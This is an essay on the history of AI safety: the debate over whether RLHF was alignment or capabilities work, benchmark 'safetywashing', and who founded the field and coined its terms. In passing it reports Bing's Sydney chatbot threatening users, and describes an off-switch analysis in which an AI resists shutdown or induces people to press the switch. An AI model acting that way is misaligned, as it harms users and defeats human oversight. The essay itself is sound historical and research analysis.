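The InstructGPT experiments give the best evidence of what this training does to a model. They compare GPT-3 with versions of it that were trained on contractors' demonstrations and rankings.

| Measure | Result for InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| Contractors' overall preference | They chose its answers over those of an equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time |
| Made-up information in tasks such as summarising | A rate of 21%, against 41% for GPT-3 |
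| Truthful and informative answers on a test of truthfulness | About twice as many as GPT-3 |
| Toxic answers to prompts that asked for respect | About 25% fewer |
| Social bias | No significant improvement |
| Some standard tests of reading and translation | Worse at first, but mixing in GPT-3's original kind of training greatly reduced the loss |

The largest gain is in general helpfulness, which matters to customers at least as much as to people worried about safety. The reduction in toxic language is much smaller. The drop in made-up information counts as both alignment and capabilities progress, because false answers can hurt people and make a product less useful.

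These results don't show how much of the improvement came from RLHF, since InstructGPT had also gone through supervised fine-tuning. This matters because Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good dialogues. Ngo tries to refute him with OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, where it reported that contractors preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model to a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ngo adds that this GPT-3 had been through supervised fine-tuning, and cites the paper's opening chart.

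The chart's caption does not support the bracket. The chart does include a supervised model with 175 billion parameters, but as the baseline for comparing all the other models. According to the caption, the small InstructGPT beat "the 175B GPT-3", and "GPT-3" refers to the models without fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues also say that InstructGPT and GPT-3 differ only in the training on human data. The result that Ngo quotes therefore reflects supervised fine-tuning and RLHF together. Ngo needed the small model's result against the supervised one, which the chart also plots, but he does not give it.

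The paper contains other support for Ngo's argument. InstructGPT won 73.4% of its comparisons with "our baseline", which seems from the context to be the supervised model. If so, contractors clearly noticed what RLHF had added. But Christiano had seen comparisons of two later OpenAI models, one with supervised training and one with RLHF, and thought the difference was real but modest. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a win rate does not measure how much better the winning answers were.

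Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested to Ngo that InstructGPT might have learned the tastes of the contractors who judged it. Ouyang and colleagues had checked this by asking other contractors, who had supplied no training data, and found that these contractors preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original ones. Ngo did not mention the check. He first said that Barnes's point made little difference, then accepted in the comments that it could reduce the effect considerably.

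The other evidence is less direct. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened and insulted some users in early 2023. Ngo says that Microsoft had not trained it with RLHF and that its behaviour shows why the method mattered. Someone made the same argument under Christiano's post in 2023, but relied on another forum user's guess about Sydney's training, so this evidence is weak. Ngo's quotation from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, is better evidence. Hassabis had doubted that RLHF would work on Sparrow, DeepMind's chatbot, but concluded afterwards that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot".

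Sydney also shows why it is hard to sort RLHF by its effects. A company will struggle to sell a chatbot that threatens its users, so if RLHF prevents the threats, it both reduces harm and makes the chatbot worth selling. One commenter under Christiano's post guessed that RLHF does more to prevent bad answers than to produce good ones, and that companies decide what to release largely by whether bad answers are prevented. If so, the commercial benefit of RLHF results from its safety benefit.

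### What would have happened without it

Habryka's case depends on the claim that RLHF would have arrived much later if alignment researchers had not worked on it. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. He also noted that no laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, which he excluded because many of the same people worked there. Habryka put the gap between the two releases at a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

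Christiano called the $10 billion figure unreasonable. He thought ChatGPT had succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become, which he thought they would have noticed anyway once GPT-4 came out. He also complained that if every event were credited with this much investment, the total would far exceed the actual investment.

Habryka then explained how he reached the $10 billion figure. He guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be between $200 billion and $500 billion, and that it could vary by about half from year to year. He attributed about half of that variation, or $50–125 billion, to how well AI products did. ChatGPT would need to account for 8–20% of that amount to be responsible for $10 billion, a share he thought was about right for by far the biggest AI product in years.

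Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining investment so broadly. Ten billion dollars was only 2–5% of such a total, and he was "probably happy to agree" to that. He also withdrew part of his objection about how effects add up. The variances of independent effects add up, rather than their sizes, so if investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent events could each have shifted it by $10 billion (100 × 10² = 100²).

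Another commenter thought Habryka's total was much too high. If four large technology companies each spent $50 billion on AI in a year, each would be paying for about 55,000 people and their equipment, but each had only 100,000 to 200,000 employees in total. A smaller total would make $10 billion a larger share of it, but would also undermine the calculation that produced the $10 billion.

They still disagreed about how much time this had cost.

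| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment because of ChatGPT | 2–5% of a year's total, if defined broadly | About $10 billion |
| How much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| Share of ChatGPT's impact due to RLHF | Small | At least half |

Habryka's figure is higher partly because he thought this money would go more directly towards general AI than most investment does, and would speed it up three to five times as much. He also worried about a race between Microsoft and Google. The estimates in weeks are for the release of ChatGPT, so quoting them as estimates for RLHF alone overstates what either man said. On Habryka's numbers, RLHF's share would be at least four to eight weeks. Christiano later added a footnote to his post with a "wild" guess that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early language models, had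 sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The percentage and the number of days are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

None of these numbers comes from data about what other companies would have done. Christiano thought Schulman's team would have built something equally good without him. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety, so this did not show that people without that concern would have done the same. Ngo's history adds to Habryka's point. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind and led the development of Sparrow, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. The companies that might have built RLHF anyway had learned about it from some of the same people. This makes it hard to believe that the researchers' choices made no difference, but it also means there is no laboratory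 outside their influence to use as a comparison.

Christiano also defended RLHF with an argument that did not depend on who else would have built it. He argued that if researchers had avoided it, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once they realised what AI could do. People in the field call this kind of stored-up progress an "overhang". Ngo thinks such reasoning can excuse almost anything, because anyone who wants to speed up one part of AI can say that some other part will limit the overall speed. A commenter defended the argument by saying that what matters is how fast AI improves once it is nearly dangerous, and that starting earlier could slow this stage. The argument is coherent, but it requires forecasting the whole course of AI development, and even some defenders of RLHF find it weak.

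In the same 2023 discussion, Christiano made two concessions that get less attention than the $10 billion. He had expected RLHF to lead to more ambitious methods, such as debate between AI systems, that would start working on fairly small language models. He was wrong about the size by about two orders of magnitude, so researchers could have spent those years on something else. He also said that the best argument for a negative impact was about safety-minded people helping to train large language models, not about RLHF. Critics who focus on RLHF may be blaming the wrong part of OpenAI's work.

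### Does the distinction still mean anything?

Ngo wants people to stop relying on lists of alignment and capabilities research, rather than to move RLHF from one list to the other. He finds "alignment research" too corrupted to be worth promoting, and says that "AI safety" now mainly describes a social group. He would instead support research that aims at deep scientific understanding and is done by people of high integrity. He approves of some work fairly close to capabilities research, such as studies of why a network's performance can get worse and then better again as the network grows.

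Ngo also does not claim that RLHF made the world worse, because that would require large-scale predictions about consequences, which he doesn't trust himself or others to make. He objects that alignment researchers brought about the opposite of their stated goal, which he calls "pessimization", and he thinks such people should not get more power. He had earlier applied the idea to activists, and *"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure* replied that ordinary mistakes explain most of his examples. The same reply could apply here, since Ngo's evidence of self-deception is much thinner than his evidence that the work sped up AI capabilities.

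*did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a response to the previous instalment of Ngo's series, expresses sympathy with his complaint about alignment research that closely resembles capabilities research. But it also expresses doubt that the people he criticises had the power to steer the companies. Ngo has promised further posts, including more on the kind of research he prefers.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team for overseeing AI systems that are hard for people to check, gave the fullest defence of RLHF in the comments. Marks agreed that the line between alignment and capabilities is not a natural one, but reached a different conclusion from Ngo. Many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, Marks argued, so progress on alignment will nearly always make AI easier to sell. Showing that RLHF sped up AI is therefore "far from decisive", because someone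 also has to estimate the benefits, which Marks thought Ngo had assumed were close to zero.

Marks counts among those benefits that current AI systems could do a lot of damage but mostly don't. Marks still thinks RLHF was the right first step, because researchers who skip a simple method cannot tell whether a complicated one is any better. In retrospect, Marks found most of Christiano's reasons sound, except those about overhangs, which seemed "bad or half-baked". Ngo accepted that many things had gone better than people expected, but attributed most of this to luck.

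Raemon, another commenter, thought the benefits were smaller than they look. Raemon argued that companies have their own reasons to fix faults that customers can see, so safety researchers gain little by fixing them early, while less visible problems may get no attention unless those researchers work on them. Others objected that a fault can be obvious enough for a company to fix without being obvious enough to make governments slow AI down, so leaving it alone would not reliably give researchers more time. Like the neglect argument for leaving out fairness research, Raemon's argument seems more useful for deciding what researchers should do next than for deciding what counts as AI safety.

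Everyone in this dispute has something at stake. Christiano was defending his own work, and Marks does similar work for a company that sells AI. Ngo was criticising a community he had belonged to, and admits he once voted down a critical post for fear of alienating OpenAI. One commenter suggested that attacking the field had since brought Ngo more status than working at OpenAI had.

If research is classified by its stated aims, the 2017 paper and InstructGPT both count as AI safety research, even though making AI useful was also a goal. A critic can accept this and still think the research was a mistake. Excluding them based on their effects would require more evidence than anyone has produced about both how much harm RLHF prevented and how soon someone else would have built it. Christiano himself wrote that further work on RLHF should count as alignment only if there is a good argument that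 it addresses an important failure.

### Measuring the difference

Some researchers have tried to separate safety from capability by measurement instead of argument. *Safetywashing* (2024) tests whether models' scores on a safety benchmark follow their general ability. If ten models rank in nearly the same order on a test of honesty as on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, a company can improve its honesty score just by building a more capable model, and could then advertise ordinary progress as safety progress.

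One of the researchers summarised the results in a comment on Ngo's post. About half of the safety benchmarks they examined were highly correlated with general capabilities, including benchmarks for alignment with human preferences, which RLHF trains for. They recommended that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark report this correlation instead of arguing that the benchmark matters for safety.

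This correlation across many models is useful evidence about benchmarks, but it does not settle how to classify RLHF. It shows that stronger models tend to please people more, not what happens when researchers apply RLHF to one model without changing its size. Ouyang and colleagues came closer to testing that, although their comparison with GPT-3 also included supervised fine-tuning. Their model pleased people much more but did worse on some standard tests, a decline they called an "alignment tax". On that evidence, a model can become better at pleasing people without becoming more capable in general.

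The result also suggests that the two sides mean different things by "capabilities". Christiano argued that RLHF does not seem to increase the abilities that make AI dangerous, and that it speeds up AI development only indirectly, by making AI more useful. Habryka was concerned about that indirect effect, which works through sales and investment. A benchmark correlation measures ability, so it cannot show how much money a more pleasant chatbot will attract.

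The *Safetywashing* results are also becoming outdated. Companies now rely much more on reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, which could change how the benchmarks relate to one another. A commenter asked whether results existed for models from 2025 and 2026, but nobody in the discussion had any. Another pointed out that the measurements are fairly cheap and that companies could make them when testing new models before release.

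## How the boundary changes the founders and the founding date

The choices that decide whether RLHF counts as AI safety also determine, when applied to the whole field, who seems to have founded it. Recent accounts differ widely. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) traces early concern to mid-2000s discussions of hypothetical superintelligent machines. Bo and colleagues trace the field's intellectual roots to a 2008 chapter by Yudkowsky and a 2014 book by Bostrom. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh start from much older efforts to keep aircraft and medicines safe.

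### Five rules applied to one list

To see how much of this disagreement comes from the rule for counting, it helps to keep the list of candidates fixed:

- **1960:** Norbert Wiener's article "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"
- **1965:** I. J. Good's paper on the first ultraintelligent machine
- **1993:** Vernor Vinge's essay "The Coming Technological Singularity"
- **1994:** Weld and Etzioni's paper on planners that avoid harm
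- **1998:** Diana Gordon's first paper on agents that stay safe as they learn
- **2000:** the founding of the Singularity Institute
- **2002:** the AAAI symposium "Safe Learning Agents"
- **2003:** a mailing-list debate between Bill Hibbard and Yudkowsky
- **2005:** the AAAI symposium on machine ethics
- **2011:** Yampolskiy's talk on AI safety engineering
- **2016:** *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*
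- **2017:** Christiano and colleagues' paper on learning from human preferences

| Rule for counting an item | Earliest item that passes | Apparent founder | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| It aims to reduce harm from AI | Article on automation | Norbert Wiener | 1960 |
| It concerns catastrophe | Paper on the ultraintelligent machine | I. J. Good | 1965 |
| It uses safety-engineering methods | Paper on agents that stay safe as they learn | Diana Gordon | 1998 |
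| It belongs to an unbroken community | Singularity Institute | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins | 2000 |
| It uses the phrase "AI safety" | Message to two mailing lists | Bill Hibbard | 2003 |

Each of the five rules gives a different founder, and the founding dates span 43 years. Yampolskiy is not the founder under any of them, although his talk has the strongest case of any work listed for passing all five. In it he aimed to prevent harm, warned of extinction, used the phrase and cited the Singularity Institute. The talk is weakest on method, because he mostly called for safety engineering rather than doing it.

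Some rows are much less certain than others. The harm rule gives 1960 mainly because the list starts there. Anyone who counts warnings can go back to at least 1863, when Samuel Butler urged people to destroy every machine in a letter that Yampolskiy used to end his paper. If the rule requires an attempt at a solution, the founders are Weld and Etzioni, who wrote 34 years after Wiener.

Under the catastrophe rule, the choice of founder depends on how explicit a warning has to be. Burden finds only a hint of danger in Good's remark that the machine must be "docile", whereas Vinge wrote openly of human extinction. A strict reader would therefore choose Vinge, though a more generous one could choose Wiener, since *Timeline of AI safety* quotes Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell's view that he had already stated the problem clearly. The rule also excludes *Concrete Problems*, which avoided extreme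 scenarios, even though other writers call it the field's landmark paper.

Gordon passes the engineering rule because she adapted formal verification, which engineers also use on aircraft systems. But if the rule requires the whole procedure in the Engineering Conception that Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe, probably nothing on the list passes.

The community rule gives different founders and founding dates depending on which present-day community a historian starts from. A historian who starts from MIRI and the people around LessWrong will trace the field back to the Singularity Institute, while one who starts from machine ethicists will trace it to the 2005 symposium and the Andersons. Following citations instead of people would go back further, because the institute's name used the word "singularity", which Vinge had popularized, and Vinge drew heavily on Good.

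Even the institute's date is open to argument. *Timeline of AI safety* reports that the institute's tax filings described its mission as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" until 2006, and that the mission changed in 2007. Someone looking for the first organisation devoted to reducing the danger, rather than to building the machine, could reasonably choose 2007. But Yudkowsky was already asking in 2001, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, whether an artificial mind would be "safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile".

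### Who coined "AI safety"?

The best-known claim about the field's name is that Yampolskiy coined it. His employer, the University of Louisville, made the claim in *Q&A* (2024), which dates the term to a 2011 publication, and again in *Heading off catastrophe* (2025), which says he "literally" coined it. In December 2025, the Lifeboat Foundation gave him its annual award for people who warn of future dangers. The foundation put the claim in the headline *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term "AI safety"* and repeated it in a press release (Lifeboat Foundation, 2025).

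The award page repeats the claim but adds little evidence, since it refers to the university's interview. Closer To Truth's *Roman Yampolskiy* uses the safer wording "widely credited with coining", which is true regardless of who used the phrase first.

Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had also used it by May 2003, when he posted a criticism of the Singularity Institute to two mailing lists. *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) argued that companies would build powerful AI systems for profit and governments would build them for political and military power. Hibbard thought that only regulation, backed by a strong public movement, could make these organisations protect everyone else. The institute had dismissed regulation in its guidelines as probably unworkable and relied on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers.

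Yudkowsky replied that Hibbard seemed to think government workers could look at an AI's design and tell whether it was safe. The next day, Hibbard (2003) answered in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that people already expected governments to regulate nuclear power. He used "AI safety" three times in that message, writing, for instance, that the place to ensure it was in a machine's values and not in its reasoning. He wanted those values to start from simple measures of human happiness.

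Hibbard used the phrase eight years before Yampolskiy's talk and meant much the same by it as people do now, so the university's claim is wrong as it stands. But Hibbard neither defined the phrase nor presented it as new, so he probably expected his readers to understand it. It joins two ordinary words, as "road safety" does, and several people may have come up with it independently. Earlier examples may well exist in other old mailing lists or journals.

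The phrase "AI safety" first appeared in an argument for government regulation. None of the recent accounts of the field's origins starts there, so none treats the first person to use the phrase as the founder.

Yampolskiy's paper does not support the larger claim either. In it, he proposed the name "AI Safety Engineering" for a new field, but he used "AI safety" without explanation, as the name of a topic that had "slowly started to appear in mainstream publications". He thought the Singularity Institute's advocacy might be one reason for this. In the later interview for MIRI, Muehlhauser likewise treated AI safety as the subject and AI safety engineering as one approach to it. Wikipedia's article on AI safety credits Yampolskiy only with the longer name, which is what the evidence supports.

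Krueger's *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* dates the adoption of the shorter name to around 2015. For later usage, it quotes Krueger's 2021 thesis, which said that "AI safety" had until recently been the most common term for technical work on existential risk from AI, but that "AI alignment" had since overtaken it.

Yampolskiy may have helped to spread the name, though Krueger does not mention him. He called for journals and conferences on AI safety research four years before the adoption that Krueger describes. To show that he did help, a historian would need to find people who took the name from him, such as people who cited his 2011 paper when they first used it.

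### First use and adoption of "alignment"

The usual date for "AI alignment" is 2014, when MIRI adopted the name at Stuart Russell's suggestion. Shapiro and Schachter had already applied "value alignment" to machines in *User-agent value alignment* (2002). They started from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which a person delegates work to someone with different interests and has to give them a reason to do it well. Their agent is a machine that perceives and does only a limited range of things, so it does not see the problem as its user does. They identified conditions the user would need in order to trust the machine, and proved that it is always possible to create them.

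They presented this work at the 2002 symposium. The contents list of AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents* includes it alongside papers on safe reinforcement learning, driver assistance, "mission-critical domains" and safe learning in monkeys. All of these topics except the last could appear at a recent AI safety workshop.

In Merton's terms, the 2002 paper is closer to an anticipation than to an adumbration, because it is clearly about a machine whose values differ from its user's. But the present use of "alignment" seems to come from elsewhere. A forum comment in *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?* traces nearly all of it at least partly to MIRI, including the name of OpenAI's alignment team. Another comment, in *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone*, is evidently by Paul Christiano, since its author used to blog about "AI control". He recalls first encountering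 the word in Russell's phrase "value alignment". Shapiro and Schachter can therefore claim an early use of the word, but Russell and MIRI have a much better claim to getting it adopted.

The participants also disagree about what "alignment" first meant. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger says that people invented the word for the hard technical problem within existential safety. In his comment, Christiano denies that it ever meant only that AI does not kill everyone. He cites an early MIRI definition, on which an aligned system "reliably pursues beneficial goals", and points out that this is broader. The 2002 paper is about alignment in this broader sense, but probably not in Krueger's, because it deals with ordinary users and machines of limited ability.

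### A history limited to existential safety

Burden's 2023 history, written with Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, shows how a declared boundary leads to a particular set of founders. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone limit themselves to risks comparable to human extinction or worse, and they divide the story into three periods:

1. **Before 2000,** writers such as Alan Turing, Good and Vinge speculated about very intelligent machines.
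2. **From 2000,** Yudkowsky and Bostrom analysed such machines as rational agents that try to achieve a goal as fully as possible.
3. **From 2014,** Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the success of deep learning attracted money and researchers, and experiments became common.

The chapter and its notes don't mention machine ethics, Wiener or Yampolskiy. The chapter mentions Asimov's laws once, alongside *Frankenstein*, as an example of an old fear that people's creations will turn against them.

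The chapter's declared scope justifies many of these omissions. A chapter on extinction doesn't need to describe MedEthEx, which advised healthcare workers about patients who refused treatment, or to cover most fairness research. Burden and colleagues also say that their section on the 2000s is primarily about two prominent researchers, so they are not claiming that nobody else worked on the subject.

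But the scope does not explain why Yampolskiy is missing, since his 2011 paper is clearly about existential safety. In it, he warned that artificial general intelligence could make humanity unnecessary and "subject to extinction", and he proposed review boards, like those for medical experiments, that could block research likely to lead to such a machine. Hibbard is missing too, although he was arguing with one of the chapter's two main figures about how to control superintelligent machines.

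Machine ethics is a harder case. Burden and colleagues present Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" as an answer to the question of which values a powerful AI should have. The proposal is that the AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Machine ethicists were asking the same question about weaker systems, and Muehlhauser and Helm had connected the two literatures by 2012. A sentence on machine ethics would have fitted the chapter, but leaving it out does not make the history wrong.

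The chapter treats practical safety research less consistently. Its last section covers Safety Gym, a set of tests in which simulated robots steer around hazards, and SafeLife, which measures unwanted side effects in a simple grid world. Burden and colleagues say that such tests are often relevant to superintelligence and also useful for nearer-term systems, such as self-driving cars. Weld and Etzioni's paper also dealt with unwanted side effects, so it should qualify by this standard, but the chapter leaves it out. The most likely explanation is that the tests came from people already connected with the existential safety community. If so, the chapter states the catastrophe rule but partly follows the community rule.

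Burden and colleagues head their section on the second period "The beginning of formal work on AI existential safety", and by "formal" they mean reasoning with decision theory and probability. The word is a little generous. In a 2012 paper, Hibbard described much of the work by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others, including his own, as "closely reasoned but not mathematical". The nearest thing to a theorem in the chapter's account of the period comes from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. It considers how much value an AI should place on people pressing its off switch:

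- If the value is too low, the AI resists.
- If it is too high, the AI has a reason to make people press the switch.
- If the AI is exactly indifferent, it has a reason to take large risks.

By then Gordon had been publishing proofs about the safety of learning agents for well over a decade, but the chapter's heading does not cover them because they were not about existential safety.

The boundary also matters to the move to "an academic discipline" that the chapter's title describes. The chapter's main sources for Yudkowsky are documents that the Singularity Institute published itself, and many of its later sources are forum posts. Machine ethics, by contrast, had an academic symposium in 2005 and a special journal issue in 2006. If the history is meant to explain how a field became an academic discipline, machine ethicists achieved this first, though with a different subject.

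### How the qualifier disappears

Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone make clear that the founders they name are the founders of existential safety. Roytburg and Miller tell a similar story about "AI safety" in general, which they say originates with philosophers like Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but they also count papers on robustness and explainability as safety research. Much of that research grew out of work on spam or medical advice, so the founders they name founded only part of the field they describe.

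Where a history of AI safety starts affects who seems to be a newcomer. If it starts with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, a specialist in robust classifiers joined the field when its agenda expanded to include that subject. But if the history includes everyone who tried to prevent harm from AI, Bostrom and Yudkowsky joined a discussion that Weld, Etzioni and Gordon had already begun.

Researchers who write the history of their own field also tend to place their own work near its start. Hibbard's 2012 paper lists recent work on the ethical design of AI, starting with his own from 2001. The list's first work by Yudkowsky is from 2004, although Hibbard had criticised Yudkowsky's earlier *Creating Friendly AI* in detail in 2003. The omission looks like a claim to priority, but Hibbard may simply have cited the newer version, since Burden and colleagues note that Yudkowsky regards most of his work from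 before 2002 as obsolete. Hibbard also mentioned the 2005 symposium on machine ethics, objecting that it dealt almost entirely with systems based on logic instead of learning.

### Four kinds of founder

Some disagreements about who founded AI safety persist because "founder" can mean the first person to state an idea, use a term, set up an organisation or start a research programme, and each meaning requires different evidence.

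| What the person founded | Evidence needed | Strongest candidates |
|---|---|---|
| An idea | A text that states the problem | Wiener and Good are early, but there is no clear first |
| A term | A dated use with the later meaning | "AI safety": in use by 2003 (Hibbard). "AI safety engineering": Yampolskiy, 2011. "AI alignment": Russell and MIRI, 2014 |
| An organisation | Records of who set it up and why | Singularity Institute: Yudkowsky and the Atkinses, 2000. Future of Humanity Institute: Bostrom, 2005 |
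| A research programme | Problems that other researchers took up | Yudkowsky, 2001; Amodei and colleagues, 2016 |

Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky do not have competing claims once these meanings are separated, because Yampolskiy proposed a name for a field and Yudkowsky helped set up an institute. The Lifeboat Foundation's headline is wrong, but its description of Yampolskiy as a founding researcher could be right, given his early work on confining dangerous systems and his call for a new field.

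Claims about who first had an idea are the least likely to be settled, because someone can usually find an earlier, vaguer version. Muehlhauser (2012), for example, finds the difficulty of specifying human values in a 1947 story about robots that protect people by interfering with everything they do.

An organisation's founders are much easier to identify than a field's, because organisations leave records. Even so, Burden and colleagues name only Yudkowsky as the Singularity Institute's founder, while *Timeline of AI safety* also names Brian and Sabine Atkins. Histories organised around ideas may leave out people who contributed in other ways.

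The remaining dispute is over where the research programme came from. Roytburg and Miller believe *Concrete Problems* turned Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's concerns into a technical agenda. However, Amodei and colleagues, who wrote the paper, described MIRI's circle as a separate community. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh instead trace the programme to systems engineering, but most of the field lacks the citations to support this.

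Letters, drafts and interviews could show what reading and conversations preceded the choice of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*. The influences might differ between problems. Safe exploration came from reinforcement learning, whereas some of the others may owe more to the people who worried about superintelligence. In that case, the paper has several origins, and no single person founded the programme it set out.
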